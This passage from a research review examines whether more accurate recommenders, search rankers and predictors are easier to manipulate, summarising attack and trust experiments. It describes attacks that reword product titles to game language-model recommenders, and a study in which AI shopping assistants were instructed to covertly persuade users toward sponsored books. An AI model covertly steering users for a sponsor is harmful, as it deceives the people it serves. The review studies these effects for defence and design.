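The contrastive versions gave the targets more exposure in all 16 comparisons, from about 5 percent more to eight times as much. The contrastive versions' overall recall stayed stable on Douban and Epinions, so an operator who tracked only recall would have missed the attack.

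The absolute numbers are small. Douban has 2,831 users in this dataset, so 28 fake accounts got a target film recommended to about 3 users under plain LightGCN and 17 under XSimGCL. A random list of 50 films from the catalogue of 36,821 would include any given film 0.14 percent of the time, and plain LightGCN recommended the targets less often than that even after the attack.

A stronger attack, which assumed full knowledge of the recommender, chose the fake interactions to spread the vectors out further and raise the targets' scores. It increased exposure on Douban to 1.0–1.8 percent for the contrastive methods, but only to 0.23 percent for plain LightGCN.

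Wang and colleagues also tested the two aims of this attack separately. Spreading the vectors, without directly raising the targets' scores, gave exposures of 0.35 to 0.57 percent on Douban. This is only limited support for their explanation, because the fake accounts still interacted with the targets, and the random attack had produced higher exposures for SimGCL and XSimGCL. Contrastive training is also not the only factor, since two other neural recommenders without it had exposures of 0.17 and 0.19 percent on Douban under the random attack, about the same as SSL4Rec.

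Even so, this comparison is better controlled than most comparisons of older methods, because the data and the underlying recommender stay the same and only the training goal changes. It also suggests why a more accurate recommender can be easier to manipulate. Contrastive training reduces the system's bias towards popular items, which lets it find good matches among the obscure items that manipulators often want to promote. At the other extreme, Riedl's supermarket sign for bananas and bread would be almost impossible to manipulate in favour of a little-known product.

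### Whether accuracy predicts exposure

If accuracy itself were the cause, the most accurate contrastive methods should also be the easiest to manipulate. Figures in *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, allow a rough check. The next table gives recall in the top 50 and the exposure of the target items, both as percentages measured after a random attack. Gowalla is a service people used to record the places they visited.

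| Method | Douban: recall | Douban: exposure | Epinions: recall | Epinions: exposure | Gowalla: recall | Gowalla: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL4Rec | 14.6 | 0.15 | 22.3 | 1.64 | 18.3 | 0.15 |
| SGL | 14.8 | 0.23 | 24.0 | 1.06 | 18.8 | 0.10 |
| XSimGCL | 14.7 | 0.26 | 23.7 | 1.34 | 18.9 | 0.11 |
| RecDCL | 14.1 | 0.24 | 23.1 | 1.15 | 18.2 | 0.13 |

On Epinions, the least accurate method gave the targets the most exposure and the most accurate gave them the least. On Gowalla, the two more accurate methods were harder to manipulate than the other two. Douban shows no clear pattern. The ranking on Epinions also changed between studies. SSL4Rec was the hardest of the contrastive methods to manipulate in the first study and the easiest in the second, which used a smaller version of the dataset. Among recommenders that use contrastive training, recall is therefore a poor guide to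 how easily someone can promote an item.

The follow-up also proposed a defence that uses the same spreading effect. Real items mostly share a few broad patterns of appeal, so a few directions can closely reproduce their vectors. Fake accounts tie a target item to an unnaturally wide range of users, so its vector fits those patterns badly. The defence flags items that fit badly and, during training, pushes each one away from the users closest to it. According to Wang and colleagues, the flagging works better with contrastive training, because in a plain recommender one direction dominates and many genuine items fit badly too.

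Against the stronger attack on XSimGCL, the defence cut exposure from 0.36 percent to zero on Douban and from 0.15 to 0.03 percent on Gowalla. Recall rose slightly on both. On Epinions, exposure fell only from 1.64 to 1.44 percent. The team suggests that most Epinions users have so few interactions that pushing items away from the users closest to them also breaks genuine matches. None of the attacks was designed to evade the defence, so an attacker who knew about it might do better.

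Deleting every flagged item removed all ten targets on each dataset, but recall on Douban dropped from 14.7 to 12.9 percent because this also deleted many legitimate items. On Epinions, a general method for removing noise from the data raised recall to 24.5 percent, more than the team's own defence did, but left exposure at 1.62 percent. A designer who compared these defences by recall alone would have chosen the noise-removal method, even though it barely reduced exposure.

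### Neural and older search rankers

Search engines also moved from simple formulas to neural networks. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared six neural rankers with five older ones. Two of the older rankers score documents with formulas based mainly on matching words, and the other three learn how to weight features that engineers chose. The paper tested how much each ranker's quality varies between queries, and how well it copes with new types of question, a new collection of documents, altered queries and manipulated documents.

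The neural rankers were less robust in most cases, but some were more robust on two of the five tests. These results are limited evidence about manipulation, because only the test with manipulated documents resembles what a website owner would do to rank higher.

The most accurate rankers gave the steadiest results across queries. BERT and ColBERT, which both start from a network already trained on a large body of text, led on this test. Average quality and variation had a correlation of −0.99. Some of that correlation may come from the measure itself, which divides each query's score by the ranker's average. Two rankers whose scores have the same variance of 0.04 but average 0.2 and 0.4 would get variations of 1 and 0.25.

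By contrast, ColBERT lost its advantage when it was tested on a new type of question. When Wu and colleagues trained and tested it on questions with numeric answers, it scored 0.325, the best of all eleven rankers. When they trained it on questions about locations instead, its score on the numeric questions fell to 0.227, below both word-matching formulas.

Three neural models that coped well with altered queries, such as misspelled ones, ranked documents less accurately than the word-matching formulas on the main web-search dataset. Wu and colleagues also cite work by Goren and colleagues on manipulated documents. It found that simple linear rankers became more robust with a stronger penalty on large weights, which fits Frankel and Kartik's advice to use a lower β than the data seems to justify.

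Later research has tried to measure the trade-off directly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, studied attacks that raise a document's position by replacing some of its words with synonyms. They split a ranker's error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = documents already in the wrong position + documents in the right position that an attack could move

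Suppose one ranker puts 10 percent of documents in the wrong position, and an attack could move another 30 percent. Its error under attack is 40 percent. A more accurate ranker might misplace only 5 percent but leave 40 percent open to attack, for a total of 45 percent. The formula allows this trade-off but does not require it, since both parts can fall at once. Designers should look at both parts, because a ranker that misplaced every document would have zero percent left open to attack.

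The standard defence is to include manipulated documents in the training data, which usually makes the ranker less accurate on ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues instead trained rankers to minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary ranking error and the difference between the rankings before and after an attack. They could calculate the second term without human relevance judgments, so they could use many more documents. In their tests on web passages, this method protected rankers better than the standard defence and kept their accuracy competitive. It targets synonym replacement, so the results do not show how well it would work against other kinds of manipulation.

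### Recommenders that read titles

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. A recommender built on one can describe a user by the titles of past purchases and predict whether another title suits that person. This helps with products that few people have rated, because the system can use the words in the title alone. It also gives sellers a new way to influence recommendations, because they write the titles.

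Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, tested this on four such recommenders. Their automated methods tried small wording changes, checked how each affected the recommender's output and kept those that helped. The next table gives their comparison of these wording changes with fake profiles on RecFormer, which represents both users and items by text. It shows the percentage of users who had a target product in their top 50.

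| Amazon category | No manipulation | Most effective fake-profile attack | Reworded titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| Beauty | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.89 |
| Toys | 0.42 | 0.43 | 1.73 |

Rewording titles multiplied exposure by about four, while fake profiles hardly changed it. Recall in the top ten fell by 1 to 5 percent of its original value when the titles changed. In a separate set of runs, the same method changed an average of three or four words per title and needed roughly 80 to 100 trial queries.

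Ordinary sales language was much less effective. Zhang and colleagues added words such as "amazing" and "perfect" to the ends of titles, and exposure fell by about 15 percent for sports and beauty products and did not change for toys. Asking a chatbot to make the titles more attractive raised exposure by 4 to 27 percent. The large gains came from searching for wording that this recommender scored highly, which shoppers might not find persuasive.

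The attackers in this study could watch the recommender's scores change as they edited an item's title. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), tested a harder task, in which attackers could not see the recommender's internal scores or the instructions its designers had given the language model. They saw only a fifth of the users' interactions and could make a limited number of queries. From these they built a smaller imitation of the recommender and used it to plan new item titles and fake accounts. They promoted five of the least popular items in each dataset, using fake accounts equal in number to 2 percent of users.

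| Dataset | Measure | No manipulation | One rewording method alone | New titles plus fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty | Top 10 | 0.0105% | 0.0079% | 0.0405% |
| Amazon beauty | Top 50 | 0.0317% | 0.0159% | 0.0927% |
| Goodreads (books) | Top 50 | 0% | 0.0587% | 0.0657% |
| Steam (games) | Top 50 | 0.0843% | 0.1055% | 0.1635% |

Among 40,226 users, the combined attack raised the number who saw the beauty product in their top ten from about 4 to about 16, nearly a fourfold increase. The attack used around 800 fake accounts, far more than the roughly 12 extra people it reached.

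The rewording method in the table produced the large gains for beauty products in the 2024 study, but here it halved their exposure in the top 50 and raised exposure for books and games. Several differences could explain the weaker result. Zhao and colleagues chose extremely unpopular items, used a different recommender, and trained it on the altered titles instead of changing the titles after training. The figures also rest on very few users, and the apparent fall in the top ten for beauty products amounts to about one user. Together, the two studies show that wording can change what a language-model recommender suggests, but the size of the effect differs widely between them.

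### Accuracy itself or new kinds of input

These experiments suggest two reasons why a more accurate recommender might be easier to manipulate. Accuracy itself might be responsible, because a system that learns more from its data also learns more of what manipulators put there. Or the cause might be a new kind of input that designers added to improve accuracy, since whoever controls that input gains influence over the output.

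Language-model recommenders fit the explanation that a recommender's sensitivity depends on the input it reads. RecFormer was easy to manipulate through titles but hard to manipulate through fake profiles, so calling it simply more or less sensitive than a collaborative filter would be misleading. The main RecFormer experiment did not compare versions of differing accuracy, so it cannot show whether a more accurate version would be easier or harder to manipulate. A cleaner test would train the same recommender on increasing amounts of data, with the same inputs, and attack each version in the same way.

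That explanation does not account for the effect of contrastive training, because LightGCN used the same data with and without it. Accuracy itself does not appear to be the cause either, since recall did not predict exposure among the contrastive methods, and the defence reduced exposure without lowering recall. The more likely cause is that contrastive training spreads out the vectors, which can both improve recommendations and make obscure items more likely to reach a list.

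Limiting the influence of any one account helps protect a collaborative filter, but it does not protect against a seller who rewrites a title. A new title needs no fake accounts and costs almost nothing once the seller has found the wording, so attack profit can rise even if the follow rate stays the same. The same is true of text on web pages, where people have already planted content for AI search. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence in which the platform rewrites titles before the recommender reads them, and found that it gave only partial protection.

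## Experiments on whether accuracy makes people follow recommendations

Fake profiles and reworded titles can get a product recommended to more people, but the seller earns nothing unless some of them act on the recommendation. Experimenters can test whether accuracy makes people more likely to follow recommendations by changing how accurate a system is, or how accurate people think it is, and counting how often people take its advice.

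### Claimed and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran three such experiments with 3,793 paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person read about 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one of the two daters wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The most telling measure is the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements with the model in which the person changed their answer to match it. Someone who disagrees eight times and switches three times has a switch fraction of 37.5 percent. Unlike a plain follow rate, it excludes cases where the person already agreed with the model before seeing its prediction.

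In the first experiment, Yin and colleagues showed 1,994 people identical predictions. They told some of them that the model had been right in 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of earlier cases, and gave the rest no figure. People who were told 90 or 95 percent generally switched to the model's prediction more often than the others. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in switching. Paying a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer made no significant difference.

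Halfway through, a screen showed each person their own score and the model's, which was always 80 percent. After that, the claimed accuracy explained only 1.4 percent of the variation. In the second experiment, with 757 people, a claim of 90 percent still produced more switching than a claim of 60 percent when the model had just got every case right, but the claim had no detectable effect when the model had got only 55 percent right.

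The third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the model's actual performance. The model got 55, 80 or 100 percent of the first 20 cases right, then made the same predictions for everyone on the last 20. People who had seen it do better switched more often, whether its claimed accuracy was 50 or 90 percent.

These results support the claim that accuracy makes people follow recommendations, but the differences in accuracy were much larger than the usual differences between recommenders. Users may not notice even a sizeable improvement. Over 20 predictions, a model that is right 70 percent of the time has about a 29 percent chance of doing at least as well as one that is right 80 percent of the time. A typical gain in offline accuracy therefore seems unlikely to change the follow rate much, unless the company advertises it.

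People also seemed to judge the model against themselves. Agreement with the model rose after the feedback screen even among people who had been told it was 95 percent accurate and then saw it score 80 percent. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model, so nearly everyone had learned that it was better than they were. Of the three explanations Yin and colleagues compared, this one fit the data best, though they had not planned the analysis in advance. This result suggests that people might rely most on a recommender when they know little about the items.

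Accuracy may affect trust differently in matters of taste. Yin and colleagues cite a study by Yeomans and colleagues in which people trusted a recommender less than they trusted other people to predict which jokes someone would find funny, even though the recommender was more accurate.

### How far a false prediction moves people

The model predicted speed daters' decisions after they had made them, but a recommender predicts an opinion that someone has yet to form, and the prediction can influence that opinion.

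Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested this on MovieLens in *Is seeing believing?*. In one experiment, members re-rated films they had rated before. When they saw no prediction, they mostly repeated their earlier rating. When they saw a prediction set one point above or below that rating, they tended to move towards the prediction. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, a press release about the study, some ratings changed from negative to positive, or the reverse. In another experiment, members rated films for the first time and leaned towards the prediction whether or not the researchers had skewed it. They did notice the manipulation in the sense that they were less satisfied with a system that gave inaccurate predictions.

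In the first experiment of *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), 206 people watched the same sitcom episode and rated it right afterwards. The researchers told some of them that a recommender had predicted they would give it 1.5 stars, and others that it had predicted 4.5, though both numbers were invented. Among people who saw the prediction before the episode, those shown 1.5 gave an average rating of 2.78 and those shown 4.5 gave 3.48. People who saw no prediction gave 3.22. Showing the prediction after the episode shifted ratings about as much.

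Two other groups saw the same numbers, but with a warning that the recommender was in an early stage of development. Their averages were 2.83 and 3.08, a gap of 0.25 of a star, compared with 0.70 without the warning. The same false number seemed to have less effect when it came from a less trusted system, so a manipulator may gain more from a system that people trust. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is. However, with only about 30 people in each group, the 0.45-star difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 0.35, so it could easily be due to chance.

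There is stronger evidence that the predicted rating itself influences how people rate. In a second experiment, with 197 people, the treatment groups saw predictions from a working recommender. Ratings were about half a star higher when the researchers had raised the prediction by 1.5 stars than when they had lowered it by 1.5. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes whose predicted ratings the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 stars in either direction. Each star of distortion moved the average rating by 0.35 stars.

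False predictions can also change what people will pay. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018), by the same four researchers, reports three experiments on digital songs. The participants were 169 college students, according to the team's account, reposted by Low (2018). In the first experiment, the star ratings were random, but the students believed that a system had calculated them from their tastes. The University of Minnesota's Carlson School reports that each extra star raised the amount a student would pay by 10 to 15 percent. The effect persisted even when students had to listen to a sample before naming a price.

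A manipulator who raises a product's predicted rating could therefore gain in two ways, by selling more copies and by charging more for each.

### How shifted ratings slow the correction

When people's ratings drift towards an inflated score, honest viewers take longer to correct it. Suppose a film has 20 honest ratings averaging 3 stars and 20 fake ratings of 5, so the site displays an average of 4. If everyone who then watches it gives it a 3, the average will fall to 3.5 after 40 more ratings and to 3.1 after 360. Now suppose that each viewer moves 35 percent of the way from 3 towards the displayed average, as people did with the jokes. It will take 77 ratings to reach 3.5 and about 1,350 to reach 3.1. The film's average still recovers eventually, but the seller benefits for much longer. (The example assumes that the site shows everyone the same average, which a personalised recommender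 would not do.)

Cosley and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Konstan, one of the researchers, said the effect of individual shilling would take longer to correct, according to Innovations Report.

The shift also makes the recommender look more accurate than it is. If someone would have given a film 3 stars but sees a prediction of 4, they would give it about 3.35, judging by the joke experiment. The site then records an error of 0.65 instead of 1, although the prediction was no better. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), which tests different ways of displaying ratings, describes how the distorted ratings contaminate users' later input to the system and make manipulation possible. An operator who relied on the error rate could think the algorithm had improved when false predictions had only influenced the ratings.

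### Assistants that argue for a product

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. About 400 participants used a search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to an assistant based on one of five leading language models of early 2026. The assistant was given one of four sets of instructions, with about 400 participants assigned to each set.

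Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with people who noticed no bias scored as zero. Participants could also swap their book for $1, and they chose again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The last column shows how the disclosure changed the share who kept their book.

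| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Assistant, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
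| Assistant told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

A high place in the search results raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book almost no higher than the 20 percent or so expected from random choice. A fake-profile attack on a recommender usually gains only a place on the list, which might be worth little in a setting like this one. People chose sponsored books much more often when the assistant argued for them. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books did not significantly change how many people chose them.

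The persuading assistants wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often added caveats about the alternatives. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant added more of these caveats. But the assistants chose their own tactics, so people who were already easier to persuade may have prompted more caveats.

These effects are large, but most participants did not care much about the choice. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet only 30 to 39 percent of people in each condition kept theirs instead of taking the dollar. These shares did not differ significantly between conditions, which Salvi and colleagues interpret as a sign that the persuaded participants had genuinely come to want their books. But the shares could also be similar because most people were indifferent to whichever book they had picked. Someone buying a laptop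 with their own money might be harder to persuade.

The experiment shows that the follow rate can rise sharply without any gain in accuracy. It did not vary how well the assistants understood readers' tastes, so it cannot show whether a more accurate assistant would be more persuasive. The researchers also gave the instructions directly to the assistants, as a company running one could. An outside seller would first have to get the assistant to promote its product.

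### Trust that survives manipulation

A manipulator's total gain depends on how long people keep following the system. Suppose an attack brings in 100 extra sales in its first month. If users become suspicious and the extra sales halve every month, the total will never reach 200. If users keep trusting the system and the false recommendation stays in place, the seller will make 1,200 extra sales in a year.

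Evidence suggests that people trust a system less when it performs badly. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen the model do poorly followed it less, and a claim of high accuracy did not reliably make up for that. Konstan similarly concluded from the MovieLens study that a system that lies gains some influence at first but loses trust over time.

A seller promoting one product might avoid this loss of trust. Yin and colleagues told people how accurate the model was, but shoppers seldom get that information, and they cannot judge accuracy well from their own experience if the prediction has already changed their opinion. The manipulation may also barely change the system's overall accuracy, as in Lam and Riedl's simulated attacks, so even users whose trust perfectly tracked overall accuracy would have almost no reason to stop following its recommendations. Users would lose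 trust sooner if many sellers manipulated the system at once, but each manipulator would have little reason to hold back because the platform and honest sellers would share the damage.

After Salvi and colleagues' participants learned exactly which books were sponsored, most of those who had already decided to keep their book still kept it. This suggests that people may keep a purchase even after discovering manipulation, at least when the item is cheap. It does not show whether they would follow the assistant's recommendations again, because each person took part in only one shopping session.

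None of these experiments both varies a system's accuracy and measures what a manipulator earns, but Epstein and Robertson (2016) designed one that comes close. Before taking part in a study of political opinion, 168 eligible US voters did practice searches for simple facts. The correct answer was always at the top of the results for half of them, but could appear elsewhere in the list for the others. The researchers hypothesized that everyday searches teach people to believe whatever ranks highest, which leaves them open to biased rankings on questions they are undecided about. Epstein, Lothringer and Zankich (2024) developed the same idea in a journal article on operant conditioning, which is learning through reward.

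That design tests whether a record of accuracy makes people easier to mislead, but it measures opinions instead of profits, and nobody has to pay to bias the ranking. To measure attack profit, an experiment would need some participants to act as sellers who can spend their own money on manipulation, and to randomly assign them to recommenders of different accuracy.

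## Experiments in which a predictor is deliberately gamed

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 1,557 people in Nairobi installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the app paid them more if their phone use resembled that of a particular kind of person, such as a high earner. The design imitates digital credit, in which lenders use phone records to decide who gets a loan. Borrowers already game such systems. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, worked out the rule and took $30,000 in a day.

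### Measuring what each behaviour costs to change

The researchers first recorded people's phone use in weeks when it had no effect on their pay. They then offered each person a random amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. (A shilling was worth about one US cent.) Comparing the two kinds of week shows how strongly people respond, which the team summarised as a cost:

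behaviour under a rule = natural behaviour + payment per action ÷ cost

The estimated cost was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. One cent per text would therefore lead an average person to send about 29 more texts a week, and one cent per call would lead them to make about two more calls. Incoming messages and calls were harder to change than outgoing ones because they depend on other people. The average length of a call was almost impossible to change, with a cost above 3 million.

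Some of these estimates are rough. In a simpler analysis, paying people a cent per text raised the number they sent by 24.5, with a standard error of 16. People also differed in gaming ability, and someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to game the predictor as someone at the 10th.

The standard method in the experiment was LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors. It picks the weights that best fit people's natural behaviour. The adjusted method fits the behaviour it expects once the rule is in force. For a rule with one behaviour, the error it tries to minimise is:

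error = truth − constant − weight × (natural behaviour + weight ÷ cost)

The method averages the squared error over the estimated range of gaming ability, because differences in people's ability to game make predictions less accurate, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. The table shows the two rules for predicting income, with weights in cents per action.

| Behaviour | Cost of changing it | Standard weight | Adjusted weight |
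|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

Under the standard rule, an average person who wants to look rich should send 0.395 ÷ 0.035 ≈ 11 fewer texts a week. With the adjusted weight on texts sent, that drops to about three. The weight on calls hardly changes, because calls are harder to fake.

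### What disclosure did to the two rules

In the last part of the experiment, the researchers randomly varied which characteristic the app predicted, which rule it used and whether participants could see the rule. Some participants learned only that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they were, for example, high earners. Others also saw the formula and sliders for working out their pay. One formula, given in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

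People who could not see the formula were poor at gaming it. Across all the rules, only 39 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75 percent when people could see it. Most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

The next table gives the typical prediction error in dollars, averaged over all the characteristics.

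| Situation | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The standard rule is slightly but significantly more accurate on historical data (first row). A designer who chose on that basis would have picked the rule that did worse by 51 cents once people knew the formula. The 51-cent difference is statistically significant for all the characteristics together (p = 0.02), though not for income alone.

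Disclosing the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23 percent. Switching to the adjusted rule and disclosing its formula produced an error 9.3 percent higher than the standard rule's error with its formula hidden. Compared with the adjusted rule's own error with its formula hidden, the increase was about 11 percent. An earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, put the 9.3 percent figure at about 8 percent.

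After disclosure, the standard rule's error reached $4.64, well below the $7.78 that the researchers' model had predicted. The model's forecast for the adjusted rule, $4.02, was close. The adjusted rules that participants faced relied on preliminary cost estimates, but the typical one captured about 90 percent of the improvement expected from the final version.

This experiment is the best evidence that a designer can anticipate gaming by real people and reduce the loss. It provides little evidence about whether accurate predictors attract more gaming, because the app's predictions were weak and the payment for fooling it did not depend on its accuracy. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income.

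Björkegren and colleagues also compared their method with two common remedies, using simulations based on the Kenyan data. One is to leave out behaviours that people can easily change, which loses useful information because some of the best predictors, such as average battery level, were easy to change. The other is to keep retraining the standard rule, which did nearly as well as the adjusted rule after about four rounds but got worse with further retraining.

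Experiments to measure these costs are expensive, so the team also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, Björkegren and colleagues calculate that a rule based on the guesses would reduce the error in predicting income after the rule is disclosed from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 they expect from measured costs. The guesses did not improve the rule for predicting intelligence.

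### Contests to rank first

The Kenyan participants could not affect one another's pay, but website owners compete for the same places in search results. Researchers have studied this competition by holding contests in which students repeatedly edit documents to move them up a ranking.

In *Competitive Retrieval*, Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues (2024) ran contests in which each document had to rank well for several differently worded queries on one topic. Some contests used a neural ranker based on BERT, and others used an older, feature-based one. In some contests, the organisers encouraged students to edit their documents with generative AI tools.

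Students tended to copy material from documents that had ranked highly in earlier rounds, as students had done in previous single-query contests. Students without AI tools copied more. Copying makes sense for someone who cannot see the ranking formula, because the winning document is the best available evidence of what it ranks highly.

Ranking well for several queries at once was much harder under the neural ranker. Its rankings varied more between different wordings of the same question, so an edit that helped with one wording was less likely to help with the others. This would not hinder a manipulator who cares about only one query. The variation may also be bad for users, since people who want the same information get different results depending on how they phrase the question.

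Nachimovsky and colleagues also prove that competing for several queries can prevent the contest from reaching a stable outcome. In their model, an author divides a document's emphasis among the queries, and each query has an ideal level of emphasis. Suppose there are two authors and three queries, each with an ideal level of 50 percent. The table shows the percentage of emphasis on each query as the authors take turns making the best possible reply to each other.

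| Step | First author | Second author | Queries won by whoever just moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30, 40, 0 | 20, 30, 50 | |
| Second author replies | 30, 40, 0 | 40, 50, 10 | 3 |
| First author replies | 50, 30, 20 | 40, 50, 10 | 2 |
| Second author replies | 50, 30, 20 | 0, 40, 30 | 2 |

The last row is the starting position with the authors and the order of the queries swapped, so the same moves can repeat forever. The outcome would be stable if both authors wrote 50, 50, 0, but these replies never lead there. If the ideal level is above 50 percent, no stable outcome exists.

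### Listeners who teach the algorithm

Ordinary users can also change their behaviour to influence a recommender, usually to improve their own recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), using a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657, each of whom listened to songs in two five-minute sessions.

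The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. The player actually chose every song in these sessions at random, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the music.

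People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used those buttons for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered most. If a recommender treated each click as a plain report of taste, the first group would appear to have much stronger opinions about music, even though the groups differed only in one sentence of their instructions.

Participants who expected personal recommendations pressed like or dislike 3.6 more times than those who did not expect them. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to show the algorithm more of their preferences.

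Participants may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. But that would not easily explain why people told about listening time clicked "like" less than people given no information, since their instructions did not mention likes. If people were acting to improve their own recommendations, as Cen and colleagues propose, information about the algorithm should have had more effect on those who expected to receive recommendations. The researchers found no strong sign of this, and suggest that people brought habits from other music services.

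Nearly half the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked so that the service would not recommend too many similar ones, and some kept separate accounts for different moods.

The promise of recommendations raised likes and dislikes by 4.7 among people who used services like Spotify more than once a week, compared with 1.5 among less frequent users. This suggests that people put more work into influencing a recommender when they expect to rely on it. But frequent users differ from others in many other ways, and the experiment did not vary how good people thought the recommendations would be.

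These listeners mostly wanted the system to understand them better, so their behaviour doesn't necessarily make it less accurate. But it does make historical data less reliable, because clicks collected when people believe that likes matter are a poor guide to what they will click when they believe something else.

### Bets that move a forecast

In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast of the event's probability. If somebody pushes the price too high, other traders can profit by betting against it, so a market might resist manipulation better the more people use it.

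Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users trade in its own currency and could, at the time, convert their winnings into donations to charity. The site's forecasts were accurate in the sense that events priced at around 40 percent had happened about 40 percent of the time. The researchers randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or leave it alone. They then tracked how the price gap between the raised and lowered markets changed.

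| Time since the bet | Gap | Share of the original gap undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half of the effect remained after two months. Earlier work had suggested that such effects vanish quickly. In a 1998 study by Colin Camerer, for example, the effect of large bets at racetracks disappeared within about 20 minutes, although he cancelled his bets before the race.

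Busier markets recovered faster. After a week, traders had undone 33 percent of the change in markets with more traders than the median, and 17 percent in the others. They had undone 47 percent where the same question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, and 23 percent elsewhere. Both differences narrowly miss significance at the usual 5 percent level. The researchers also could not randomly assign how busy a market was, so something else about popular questions may explain the result. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63 percent of the change remained.

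The experiment therefore partly supports the idea that well-used forecasts resist manipulation, but only if "well-used" means traded by many people. People who read the forecast and act on it without trading do not correct the price. A market with many readers and few traders would be worth manipulating and slow to recover.

Trust can also slow the recovery. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders partly adjust their own beliefs to the market price:

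new belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × own belief

Suppose a trader privately puts an event at 40 percent, and a manipulator pushes the price from 50 to 55. Let λ be the weight the trader gives the market price. If λ is 0.2, the trader's belief rises from 42 to 43 percent, so the trader thinks the new price is much too high and bets against it. If λ is 0.8, the belief rises from 48 to 52 percent, and the trader has less reason to bet. If λ is 1, traders believe whatever the price is, and nobody corrects it. A market's record of accuracy gives traders a good reason to have a high λ. A second forecast on Metaculus might help because it gives traders something else to go by.

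The researchers bet only in markets where moving the price by 5 percentage points would cost $2 or less. Under the pricing formula in their model, raising a price from 50 to 55 percent in a market with 1,000 shares on each side costs 105.5 units of Manifold's currency, or about $1.06, and buys 201 shares. If the true probability is 50 percent, those shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so the manipulator expects to lose only 5 cents.

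Larger markets cost more to move, which should make attacks less profitable. But Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price change of the same size to last longer there, because reversing it would also cost more and an expensive bet looks better informed. They have not tested this. In a follow-up on 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, they moved prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. The effects again faded but did not disappear during the six days with complete data.

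Forecasts can also lose influence even when nobody has manipulated them. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022), managers made too little use of market prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone had a similar effect and led to worse decisions.

### Reward models under optimisation

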